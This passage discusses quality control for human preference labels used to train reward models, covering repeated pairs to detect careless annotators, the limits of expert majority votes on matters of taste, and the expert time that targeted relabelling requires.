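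Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that, even with a test that makes the best possible use of the labels, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on three of four real datasets. They point out that a company able to afford this could have experts label the data instead. They suggest giving annotators some pairs twice without telling them. If careful annotators contradict themselves 5% of the time, those who guess on a fifth of the pairs would do so 14% of the time. About 110 repeated pairs would be enough to tell the two groups apart, however much people's preferences differ.

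Assuming a fixed 5% is optimistic for hard cases, because even a careful person may give different answers when a pair is close. Repeating the labelling also can't detect a mistake that a person or an AI judge makes consistently.

More evidence or a specialist may settle a disagreement about a fact, but not one about a preference. If 60% of qualified people prefer one answer's tone, a majority vote of five experts would match the majority's preference only 68% of the time. This is a practical reason to keep the share of votes each answer receives, as Coyne recommends, instead of paying more experts to pick a single winner.

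Hard cases may also take longer to judge. In the example with 10,000 pairs, 40% of doubtful labels are wrong, compared with 20% of randomly chosen ones. Targeting therefore finds more errors per hour only if a doubtful pair takes less than twice as long to check as a random one. In He and colleagues' study, experts spent about 2.8 minutes labelling and explaining each disputed statement. At that rate, the 9,700 human labels that RLTHF needed for HH-RLHF would take experts about 450 hours. Trials with simulated experts don't count this time, or the time experts would spend waiting for new reward models between rounds. Xu and colleagues recommend dividing the human labels into about two batches, because they saw no significant benefit from smaller ones.
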